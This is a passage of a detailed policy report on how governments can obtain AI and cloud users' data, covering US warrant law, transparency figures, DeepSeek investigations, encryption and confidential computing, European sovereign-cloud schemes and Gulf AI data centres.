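The order did not give the chats to the police, but OpenAI still had them, and a legal hold in a copyright case does not exempt records from a criminal warrant. Investigators can also place a smaller hold on records by sending a preservation request. Anthropic counted seven of these requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts.

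### What a promise to keep data in the UAE covers

AI companies serve users in different regions through different legal entities. OpenAI's and Google's Irish companies serve the European Economic Area and Switzerland. OpenAI's users in Britain, the Gulf and Africa deal with its American company. Anthropic's Irish subsidiary is responsible for British users' data as well, and its American parent is responsible for most other users' data. OpenAI's Irish company requires an order authorised by a judge before it gives Irish police any data, even account records. However, an American court may find that the parent company controls the records, as with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary.

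OpenAI also sells some customers a promise about location. In August 2026 it extended "inference residency" to the United Arab Emirates, so that business and university customers can have its models process their prompts there as well as storing their data there. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* describes this as keeping the running of the model entirely within national borders. The terms in OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* are narrower:

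| Data or process | Location |
|---|---|
| Saved chats, files, memory, custom chatbots and their backups | UAE |
| Running the model on graphics chips | UAE, for two models |
| Extracting text from uploaded files, routing requests | Possibly elsewhere |
| Web searches and connected apps | Wherever the outside company handles them |
| Account data, log-ins, billing, usage statistics, logs without content | Possibly elsewhere |

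If a bank in Dubai uploaded a confidential contract, a computer outside the UAE might extract the text before a chip in the UAE analysed it. OpenAI says it automatically deletes data it holds only temporarily outside the region.

Abuse-monitoring logs can contain full conversations. Developers who choose the UAE region must first get OpenAI's approval for settings that keep most content out of these logs. Even then, OpenAI keeps any image that its software flags as possibly showing child abuse, and reserves the right to require retention for particular customers. The terms for ChatGPT's large business customers do not mention abuse-monitoring logs by name, so a careful customer would address them in its contract. Smaller firms on the ChatGPT Business plan get much less protection. OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* discloses that even when a customer picks a region outside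 the United States, a copy of every prompt and reply is held in the United States for a limited time.

The American control test makes most of these distinctions irrelevant to an American order. OpenAI must be able to retrieve saved chats to show them to users, so a judge would very probably find that it controls them, even if an Emirati company owns the building and the disks. The warrant would go to OpenAI in the United States. The UAE has no executive agreement with Washington, so OpenAI would have to rely on comity if it objected that Emirati law forbade the disclosure. The residency offer includes no commitment to store the names and payment details of the bank's staff locally.

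### Whether a prompt is a communication

The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of communications, but a person typing to a chatbot is not obviously communicating with anyone. If prompts fell outside the Act, American police would lose one reason to get a warrant for them, and AI companies would be free to hand them to foreign police.

The case for treating chatbot conversations as contents under the Act is strong. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) observes that courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for more than 20 years, even though one end is a machine. Courts have also counted search queries and the details people type into online forms as contents. She cites Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell's argument that Congress meant the Act to cover data people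 upload purely for their own use. The chatbot's reply qualifies too, because the Act defines contents to include information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning". By that definition, a safety score that labels a chat as about weapons might also be contents, although a company could easily file it with its account records.

Courts had not applied the Act's definitions to AI companies when Pfefferkorn wrote. Lawyers on a panel summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots. They were less sure about constitutional protection, because a user who connects a chatbot to several outside services may have a weaker claim to privacy.

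That uncertainty is greater for foreigners. Pfefferkorn concludes that the Act requires a warrant for prompts, but its text is less strict about stored files. The usual practice of getting a warrant rests on *Warshak*, a ruling under the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that this ban did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, so a foreigner using the service in Accra cannot count on the ban to require a warrant.

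The Act itself protects foreigners. In 2011 a federal appeals court applied it to emails that an Indian citizen had stored on a Microsoft server in the United States, and refused to let a company that was suing him obtain them. Foreign users also benefit from company policy. OpenAI's American company gives US police content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Pfefferkorn notes that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is vaguer and asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

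Classifying prompts as content also helps protect users from governments other than that of the United States. Ghanaian police who wanted a dissident's chats would normally have to request them through the US government, but they could ask the company directly for the dissident's name and log-in history.

Classifying an AI company as a communications or computing service under the Act gives its users the protection of a warrant, but it also lets American intelligence agencies send the company directives under Section 702, which uses the same definitions. The agencies can use these directives to collect the data of foreigners outside the United States without a warrant.

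### The first known warrant for ChatGPT data

In October 2025 a court in Maine unsealed the first publicly known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data. Brewster (2025) revealed the warrant in the *Forbes* article *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse websites, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared some prompts and replies. Gizmodo reports that the prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes.

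The government asked OpenAI for the person's name, address and payment data, and for details of their other conversations. OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and the government has since arrested a suspect. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, judges that this warrant was properly limited. The warrant gave good reasons to suspect one user, and the two long, distinctive replies in it made OpenAI very unlikely to pick out the wrong account.

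She is concerned about the method. The investigators had some text and wanted to find the account it came from, which suggests that OpenAI can search its records for a phrase. Police could next ask for everyone who had typed a particular question. Google received similar warrants for everyone whose phone had been near a crime. After it began answering them, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. OpenAI's policy requires officials to identify the accounts they want unambiguously, which gives the company grounds to refuse this kind of search.

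Such a search would also cover users regardless of country. An investigator who starts with a prompt does not know where its author lives, so the company and the court may learn that the user is foreign only after the company has found the account.

### How often governments ask

Requests to OpenAI have grown about elevenfold in 18 months, while those to Anthropic remain few. The numbers in brackets are requests that led to disclosure, where the company has given them:

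| Company and period | Account records | Content | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

OpenAI's 146 disclosures of account records in late 2025 covered 307 accounts, or about two each. Governments were evidently asking about individuals rather than collecting customer lists, at least through the kinds of request in these reports. Intelligence demands are reported separately. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 of them for 2024, the lowest range it uses, so it may have received none.

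AI companies disclose far more user data through reports they initiate than in response to government requests. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to police in the United States and abroad. OpenAI filed 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received.

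On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. DW reports that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to report any malicious activity to it. The Stored Communications Act limits how far Anthropic can identify users in those reports without an order to do so, but it has exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the company's rights and property. Anthropic's count of government requests would not include foreign users it reported this way.

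### DeepSeek and the regulators

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, and in early 2025 it told users in its privacy policy that it stored their data in China, including account details, prompts, uploaded files and network addresses. Because the company and the records are both in China, the duties to help the police and state security plainly apply, and a Chinese official who wants a foreign user's chats does not need to argue about control of a subsidiary.

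In January 2025, Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It contained more than a million log entries, some with users' chat histories in plain text. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem.

That month Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The second claim was weak, because that law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if they have no office there. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

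South Korea's investigation produced the most specific findings. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 while the Personal Information Protection Commission examined the app. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States without their consent. The commission also found that DeepSeek had sent the text of prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security and the service, and had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to destroy the transferred prompts, and downloads resumed at the end of the month under a revised privacy policy.

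The commission had found undisclosed transfers between companies. It did not report that the Chinese government had obtained anyone's chats, and neither did the Italian authority when it issued its order. Berlin's data protection commissioner relied on the risk of such access. She concluded in June 2025 that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was protected in China to a standard equivalent to the EU's. Since DeepSeek had ignored her request to withdraw the app, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it. Unlike DeepSeek, both companies had offices and assets in Europe. Other governments restricted use by their own staff. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices.

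These measures concern DeepSeek's own app and website. The company also publishes the weights of its models, so a firm in Lagos can run one on its own machines without sending prompts to DeepSeek in Hangzhou. The firm then holds the chats, and Nigerian officials can order it to produce them.

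## What encryption, local ownership and sovereign clouds can and cannot protect

A customer can try to keep records from a foreign government by encrypting them so that its provider cannot read them, or by choosing a provider over which that government has little power. Encryption works well until a machine has to process the data. "Sovereign" clouds, which promise independence from foreign law, try to limit the government's power mainly through local ownership. Under either approach, someone still has to know who the customer is and how much it owes.

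### Who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Large cloud companies routinely encrypt what their customers store, but a company that also holds the key can unscramble the data when it receives an order. The main designs on sale give different results:

| Design | Who can read the content | What an order could get from the provider |
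|---|---|---|
| Provider holds the key | Customer and provider | Readable files |
| Customer controls a key kept in the provider's key service | Customer, and the provider's machines when they use the key | Readable files if the provider can make its service use the key without the customer's permission |
| Customer keeps the key on its own equipment | Customer, and the provider's machines while they work on the data | Encrypted files, and perhaps readable data captured during processing |
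| Customer encrypts before upload | Customer only | Encrypted files, their sizes and the times of upload |
| Confidential computing | Customer, and the program it has approved | Encrypted memory, unless someone defeats the hardware |

When the cloud provider holds the key, encryption protects files only from people other than the provider. A thief who steals a disk from a data centre in Lagos can't read it, and neither can a technician who works for the building's landlord. The provider can still decrypt the files, so an American warrant has the same effect as if they were not encrypted.

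Many providers also sell "customer-managed keys", but some of these products give customers less control than the name suggests. The customer can delete the key and decide which programs may use it, but the key stays in a device that the provider runs. Providers say their staff can't take keys out of these devices. This helps protect against a dishonest employee, but a government order is addressed to the company, which writes the software that tells the device when to decrypt.

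A customer gets more protection by keeping the encryption key on its own equipment. The provider's system then needs that equipment to unlock each file, and the customer can refuse. If the provider receives a warrant for stored files while the customer is refusing, it can hand over only encrypted data. But whenever the customer lets the provider's machines work on a file, a readable copy passes through their memory. A wiretap order or a Section 702 directive, which can require technical assistance, might force the provider to capture that copy.

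Encrypting data before upload closes that gap because the provider never receives the key. Apple's Advanced Data Protection works this way. The approach suits backups and archives, but not a customer who rents chips to train a model, because the chips have to process unencrypted data. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they require so much extra computation that they suit small calculations far better than large language models.

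Officials can also demand the key from the customer if they have power over the customer and don't mind alerting it. Or they can try to make the provider redesign its product, as Britain did with Apple. American law is unsettled on this. In 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI open a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in.

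### Processing in protected memory

Confidential computing aims to protect data while a machine is using it. The processor sets aside part of its memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip, so the provider's administrators see only scrambled data there. Nvidia has built a version into its AI chips since the H100, so customers can use it for model weights and prompts as well as ordinary files.

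Before sending any data, the customer needs proof that the protection is on. When the protected program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer compares this fingerprint with the fingerprint of the program it meant to run, and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. If both match, the customer sends the key that unlocks its data. If the provider has altered the program, for example to save a copy of every prompt, the fingerprint changes and the customer can withhold the key.

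A compelled provider could therefore hand over much less, but the protection is weak against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. With those keys, they could also produce false proofs that a program was running in protected memory. The chip makers consider attacks that need physical access to be outside the scope of the technology's protection.

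Physical access to the server matters more for government demands than for ordinary hacking. The operator of a data centre in Lagos can attach a device to a server there, which a criminal in another country can't do. A government may be able to order the operator to attach one or to let in someone who will. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, which is usually American, not to sign a false fingerprint. No government is publicly known to have forced a manufacturer to do so.

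A chatbot's approved program belongs to the AI company, and protected memory doesn't stop that program from saving users' conversations if it is designed to. Apple addresses this in Private Cloud Compute, which runs some AI features for iPhones, by deleting requests after answering them and publishing the server software for outsiders to inspect. A service that lets users return to old chats can't delete its readable copies unless it encrypts the history with a key that only the user holds.

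### Why account records stay readable

All of these designs protect content, but the provider still needs a name for the contract, a card or bank account to charge, and a log-in system that records when and from where someone connects. It also has to track what it rents out. If a customer in Accra uses 4,000 chips in confidential mode for three months, the provider can't read the model, but its scheduling system records which account had the chips and for how long. An official could reasonably infer from the bill alone that the customer was training a large model.

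A customer can conceal its identity from a cloud provider by buying through a reseller, but the reseller then holds the records that identify the customer and may be easier for a government to pressure. Since November 2026, the American chip rule has also given operators a strong reason to find out who resellers' customers are. Confidential computing makes that rule harder to follow, because an operator that can't see a Chinese retailer's program has to rely on the retailer's statement that it is using the chips to rank products.

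Schwartz's *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* (2018) warns that the CLOUD Act encourages providers to document their users' nationality and location, since a company needs those facts to object to some orders. He compares these records to the customer files that banks must keep, and expects them to reduce users' privacy. A provider that wants to defend its foreign customers in court therefore has a reason to collect more of the records that governments can most easily demand.

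Providers can reduce the risk by keeping less data. They can delete network addresses after a few days, or record monthly totals instead of a detailed log of every job. But tax and accounting laws usually require them to keep customers' names and invoices for years.

### One order, three cloud designs

Schwartz argues that when American investigators have a warrant for one user's files, the result depends on how the provider has built its cloud, and that judges have paid too little attention to this. He distinguishes three cloud models.

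Google's data shard cloud continually moved pieces of files between countries, but Google could open users' data only through a legal team in the United States. In 2017 Thomas Rueter, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, ruled that a warrant for such data was not extraterritorial because the search would happen when FBI agents read the copies in Pennsylvania. This design gives foreign customers the least protection because it is the least tied to any one country, so no other state has a clear claim that a court could weigh.

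A data localization cloud keeps files in one country or region. Microsoft's Irish system was only a partial example, because staff in Redmond, Washington, could open the emails as well as staff in Dublin. The Second Circuit still ruled for Microsoft because the server was in Ireland. Judge Dennis Jacobs disagreed. He thought only access mattered, and wrote that Microsoft "need only touch some keys in Redmond". The CLOUD Act has since adopted something close to his view. In a complete version of data localization, nobody in the United States can open the files, so the provider has a better argument that it lacks practical control. But if the provider owns the local company, it can probably order that company to send the files.

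The data trust model separates running the network from controlling access to the data. Schwartz's only example was Microsoft Cloud Germany, which stored data in Frankfurt and Magdeburg. Microsoft built the system, but T-Systems, an independent German company, was the trustee and held the encryption keys. Microsoft's staff could reach customer data only for limited purposes such as maintenance, and only with T-Systems' permission and under its supervision. They lost access when the task ended. T-Systems handled all government requests.

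A warrant served on Microsoft would probably have produced nothing readable, because Microsoft had neither the legal right to the data nor the key. Investigators would have had to approach the German authorities or T-Systems, the trustee. But T-Systems belongs to Deutsche Telekom, which also controls T-Mobile US, so an American court might have found a way to pressure the parent company. Nobody publicly tested this. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021, saying that its isolation from the company's global cloud limited what customers could do with it.

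The three models differ much less in the protection they offer if investigators have only a subpoena for the user's name and payment details. Splitting files, storing them in Ireland or giving the keys to a trustee does not protect a customer list in the American company's billing system, so a customer that wants to protect its identity has to check which company bills it.

### A question under oath

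On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that data French public bodies entrusted to Microsoft would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not guarantee it, but that it had never happened. He also said Microsoft challenges requests it considers unfounded.

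European politicians have quoted the first half of that answer ever since, though it revealed nothing new about the law. Any executive of an American cloud company would have had to say the same about data the company could read. The second half deserves some weight too, since Microsoft's own figures show very few disclosures of European business customers' content. But a ministry signing a ten-year contract has to consider what a future American government will ask for, and it can't predict that from a record of few demands. Carniaux could have given a firmer answer about files that Microsoft could not decrypt.

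### French owners, American software

France's answer is SecNumCloud, a certification that its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. Certification lasts three years, and the holder must pass an audit every year (EconoTimes, 2026). The current version has rules on ownership as well as technical security. The provider must have its head office in the EU. No single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24 percent of it, and non-EU shareholders together may hold no more than 39 percent.

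The provider may still use American software. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, sells a version of Google's cloud and received the qualification in December 2025. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which sells a version of Microsoft's. In both cases, the French company runs the machines and signs the contracts. An order could require Google to produce what it controls, which should not include S3NS's files.

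This design also protects account records better than encryption can. SecNumCloud bars providers from letting non-EU suppliers obtain customers' data, including technical data that contains information about customers, such as user identities and logs. Google can sell software to S3NS without learning which hospitals or ministries use it.

Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026 with its own billing and metering systems, so customer records as well as files can stay in the EU. This is unusually thorough localization. But Amazon owns the companies that run the cloud, and under the American control test, US courts can usually make an owner retrieve what its subsidiary holds.

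European ownership does not fully protect customer records from foreign demands. Thales does a great deal of business in the United States, and a US court with jurisdiction over it could ask whether it controls S3NS's records. A Canadian court ordered OVH, which has SecNumCloud qualification for some of its services, to produce customer records, and the order did not rest on OVH having an American parent. Operators that run American software also depend on the supplier for updates. They can inspect the code before installing it, but it is hard to be sure that millions of lines contain nothing that sends data out. A French operator is also fully subject to French orders, which may concern customers in other countries, such as Ghana.

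### The EU's four levels

The European Commission wants a common scheme for the whole EU. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which it proposed on 3 June, starts from a market in which three non-European companies hold more than 70 percent and European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. Public bodies could buy cloud services only from providers that met one of four "Union assurance levels". Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) summarises the requirements:

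| Level | Ownership | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited software flaws to foreign authorities |
| 2 | Any, but a foreign-controlled provider needs safeguards against foreign access to customer data and exposure to foreign sanctions or trade controls | All staff and equipment that run the service in the EU; an EU security certificate; audits of foreign source code |
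| 3 | EU owners, or owners from a country the Commission has approved | An independent audit, as for levels 2 and 4 |
| 4 | No control from outside the EU, without exceptions | Control of all the software, with no foreign company controlling its development |

Providers could certify themselves for level 1. Member states would assess which public services need a higher level, and Inside Global Tech expects their answers to differ. A French-owned service built on Google's software might qualify for level 3 but would probably fail level 4, because Google controls the software's development.

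Level 2 would matter most for American companies. They could try to meet it by encrypting data and giving European customers the keys. That would work for stored files, but if "customer data" means only what customers put on the machines, an American parent could still hold customers' names and bills.

The condition on trade controls would be harder to meet for AI, because the American chip rule applies to operators of any nationality. Even a European company at level 4 that ran enough Nvidia processors would have to investigate who owns its customers.

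None of this is law yet. According to EconoTimes, EU governments aim to adopt the Act in the last quarter of 2027, and it would apply a year after it enters into force, so providers would not have to comply before late 2028.

### Washington's reply

On 23 November 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable telling American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act. The State Department has not published the cable, but Reuters saw it, and *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns as Rubio directs diplomats to defend* (The News International, 2026) summarises the Reuters account. The cable names SecNumCloud and the EU proposal as measures that shut out American providers, and says that similar objections have reached Malaysia. Diplomats have until 19 December to raise the matter with foreign governments.

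Rubio argues that American law has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and a right to judicial review. He also points out that many other countries can demand data across borders. He rejects comparisons with China, whose laws, he says, compel companies to hand over data without due process or a right of appeal.

The second argument is correct, as OVH's case in Canada shows, but it doesn't explain why Europeans worry more about American orders than about Canadian or Belgian ones. American companies hold most of the market, so the United States can reach more data than countries with similar legal powers. Belgium can order Microsoft to produce data about Belgian users, but it has no comparable company of its own that it could order to produce data about Americans.

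The arguments about safeguards and China are strong for content warrants but weaker for subpoenas and Section 702, which let officials target a customer without a judge's approval.

In the cable, Rubio is open about its commercial purpose, warning of rules that "block US companies from significant and growing market opportunities". Geist (2026) describes a two-part strategy in which the United States uses the CLOUD Act to claim access to data anywhere and trade policy to pressure countries that move data out of its reach. As support, he cites the US government's 2026 report on trade barriers, which lists more than 30 countries that restrict cross-border data access. Geist observes that the report never mentions the CLOUD Act as a reason for the restrictions. The report also puts Canada's plan for a sovereign cloud in the same category as China's ban on foreign providers.

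Some of these measures clearly favour local firms. The EU proposal would let public buyers give extra points to bidders that build up European technology, which does not affect who can read a file. Washington would have a better case if it objected to those provisions and separately offered foreign customers stronger protection from its own orders.

### Disclosure and disconnection

European governments also fear that an American company could stop serving them, by its own choice or on the US government's orders. The Commission's proposal treats this as a separate risk from foreign access to data. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court as a whole.

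On 12 June 2026, nine days after the Commission published its package, the US order barring foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models led the company to suspend them worldwide. Customers lost a service they relied on, though nobody's prompts had gone to a government. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* argues that the episode did more for the sovereignty agenda than any official statement could have.

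In a cable of 16 July, Rubio sent diplomats separate talking points about this fear of a "kill switch", including that there was no government "magic button", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Rubio tells diplomats to push back on tech 'kill switch' talk*, which carried the Reuters report. That was hard to argue a month after a government order had switched off two products worldwide. CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026) describes an earlier cable, sent in February, which argued that rules on foreigners' data could interfere with AI services.

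Preventing a provider from disclosing data and preventing a loss of service require different remedies. A customer that holds its own keys can stop a provider from reading its files, but the provider can still close the account, leaving the keys useless unless the customer has a copy of the files elsewhere. A local operator such as S3NS could keep its machines running if Google withdrew, but the service would become unsafe over time without security updates. Under the EU proposal, the Commission could approve a foreign country's owners for level 3 only if, among other conditions, that country cannot force cloud providers to degrade or interrupt their services. After June 2026, the United States would struggle to meet that condition, even if it repealed the CLOUD Act.

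Protecting against disconnection can increase exposure to government demands for records. A ministry that fears being cut off might keep a second copy of its data with a provider from another country. It could then survive the loss of either provider, but both would hold its account records, and either provider's home government could demand them.

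## Who can reach records in a Gulf data centre

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States, mostly with American chips and partners. The host state, the provider's home state and the United States, as the supplier of the chips, may all have an interest in a customer's records there. If the provider is American, the US government has power over it both as its home government and as the regulator of its hardware.

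### Who owns and runs the sites

The largest project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the biggest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. He is also the country's national security adviser, which gives him an interest in what the campus's tenants are doing.

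The campus's first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished and begun commissioning two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts. In September 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were also in talks to become tenants at the campus, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025).

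Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. The Straits Times reports that the UAE will probably spread the campus's remaining capacity around the country. Moving a server from Abu Dhabi to Fujairah leaves it under the same federal law, but a customer that moves its work out of the UAE to avoid attacks places its records in a new host state with its own laws.

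The main local company in Saudi Arabia is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Amazon expected to open its own Saudi cloud region in December 2026 and will make up to 50 megawatts available with Humain by 2028, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

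Chinese providers operate in both the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Alibaba Cloud has data centres in Dubai and sells its services in Saudi Arabia through a joint venture with local partners. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023.

| Service | Owner of the site or the local company | Home state of the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 | United States, for services that OpenAI or Oracle sells |
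| G42's own clusters, including those of its cloud company, Core42 | G42 | UAE, though this may change in 2027 |
| Microsoft and Amazon regions in the UAE | The American company or a landlord | United States |
| Humain | Saudi Public Investment Fund | Saudi Arabia, or the United States if an American partner is the seller |
| Alibaba Cloud in Dubai and Huawei Cloud in Riyadh | The Chinese company or a landlord | China |

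Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a seat on its board. This is weak evidence that Microsoft controls G42's customer files. But TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) reports that the deal also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 uses its technology. An American order can reach anything Microsoft copies during an audit, because the copies are in Microsoft's possession.

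### Published terms of the chip approvals

At first the United States approved chips for the UAE only if American companies would own them. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* describes October 2025 approvals that covered firms such as Oracle but not G42. The following month Washington authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute's policy memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* still discussed whether the requirements should be made public.

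In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), that lets Emirati government agencies receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. The rule also covers G42, Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Government contractors and other state-owned Emirati companies do not qualify automatically.

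The exemption applies only if the recipient and "all end users" are on the approved list. In export law, an end user is normally whoever receives an item abroad and ultimately uses it. The rule does not specify whether this includes someone who rents the chips over a network. A tenant probably does not need to be on the list, because the bureau has long held that renting out computing capacity is not an export, and because G42 could otherwise sell computing power to almost no one.

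The published rule has no form for customers to fill in, but it keeps the export-control rules on particular uses and users. Section 744.24, the November 2026 rule on remote access, therefore still gives these operators reason to find out who owns a large customer. The bureau also has an export control officer in the UAE, who can follow up a doubtful answer more easily than officials in Washington could.

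G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027. To keep them, the companies must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that another option was to set up a new American company. G42 had made no final decision and would not comment on the talks.

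Besides securing chips, such a sale could expose G42's records to US warrants. If an American company held most of G42's shares and could direct its management, American courts would probably find that it controlled G42's records. A US warrant served on that company could then cover files belonging to an Emirati hospital. The UAE's own agencies would keep their power over G42, because its buildings and staff would still be in Abu Dhabi.

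### Reported monitoring terms

Most of what outsiders know about the security conditions comes from G42 and American officials. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic growth, energy and environment, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". According to TNW, he said it would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules.

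G42 says it developed its Regulated Technology Environment with guidance from both governments. The system includes physical and software access controls, staff screening, separation of regulated equipment, and continuous monitoring and logging. *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a G42 press release published by AAP, describes the system as approved under the Commerce Department's guidelines.

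Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* adds that the system will verify the chips' location. MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Announces Assurance Framework To Secure Advanced US AI Chips* reports plans for tracking at the level of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Counting tokens does not necessarily require reading them, but a precise count for each customer shows how heavily that customer uses the cluster and when its use changes.

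The public descriptions do not make clear whether American officials see customers' names, receive an alert when something looks wrong, or get only a periodic report. If the shared system includes names, officials can identify a Kenyan company on a G42 cluster without serving an order on anyone, but if it shows only where the chips are, they still have to ask G42 who is using them.

It is unclear whether Humain has accepted the same arrangements as G42. The Commerce Department described both companies' obligations in the same words, but G42's account of its monitoring covers only G42.

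### State access under Emirati and Saudi law

The UAE's federal privacy law, passed in 2021, does not restrict the state much. It excludes government data, government bodies that control or process personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. A company may also process personal data without the person's consent to meet a duty under another Emirati law. The privacy law protects individuals, so it gives little protection to company information such as a chip count or an unpublished model.

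Emirati prosecutors have powers that belong to judges in some other countries. With the attorney general's approval, they can seize correspondence and record conversations when an investigation requires it. The state security agency has its own 2003 law, which human rights groups criticise for giving it broad powers with little judicial control. If a server is in Abu Dhabi, officers can also go to the building without having to persuade a foreign court that the operator controls the disks.

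Saudi Arabia's privacy law covers public bodies, but with wide exceptions. A public body doesn't need consent to process personal data for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements. A company may disclose personal data to a public body that needs it for the public interest, security, the courts or enforcing another law. The head of the public prosecution can order correspondence to be seized and calls to be recorded if that would help establish the truth about a crime. Recording orders last ten days but can be renewed.

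The Saudi regulator's cloud rules also bar providers from giving customers' data to a foreign authority unless Saudi law permits it or the customer agrees. An American company with a Saudi cloud region could cite this rule when it receives an American warrant, but a US judge would weigh it as judges have weighed French and Chinese prohibitions. Saudi Arabia has no executive agreement with the United States, so the company could not use the CLOUD Act's special motion.

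### The financial free zones

The Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market are financial free zones, each with its own companies register, commercial laws and English-language courts. Because the zones also have their own data protection rules, which resemble the EU's, the UAE's federal privacy law does not apply to companies in them.

Under the Dubai centre's law, a company that receives a government request for data must take care to check that the request is valid and proportionate, and must assess the risk to the people whose data it would disclose. Where practicable, it must also get written assurances that the authority will respect those people's rights. Federal law requires less. These extra duties give a company's lawyer grounds to question a police request for a whole customer list when only one person is under investigation.

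Federal law exempts the zones from federal civil and commercial legislation, but federal criminal law still applies. A company therefore cannot avoid an Emirati criminal investigation by registering in one.

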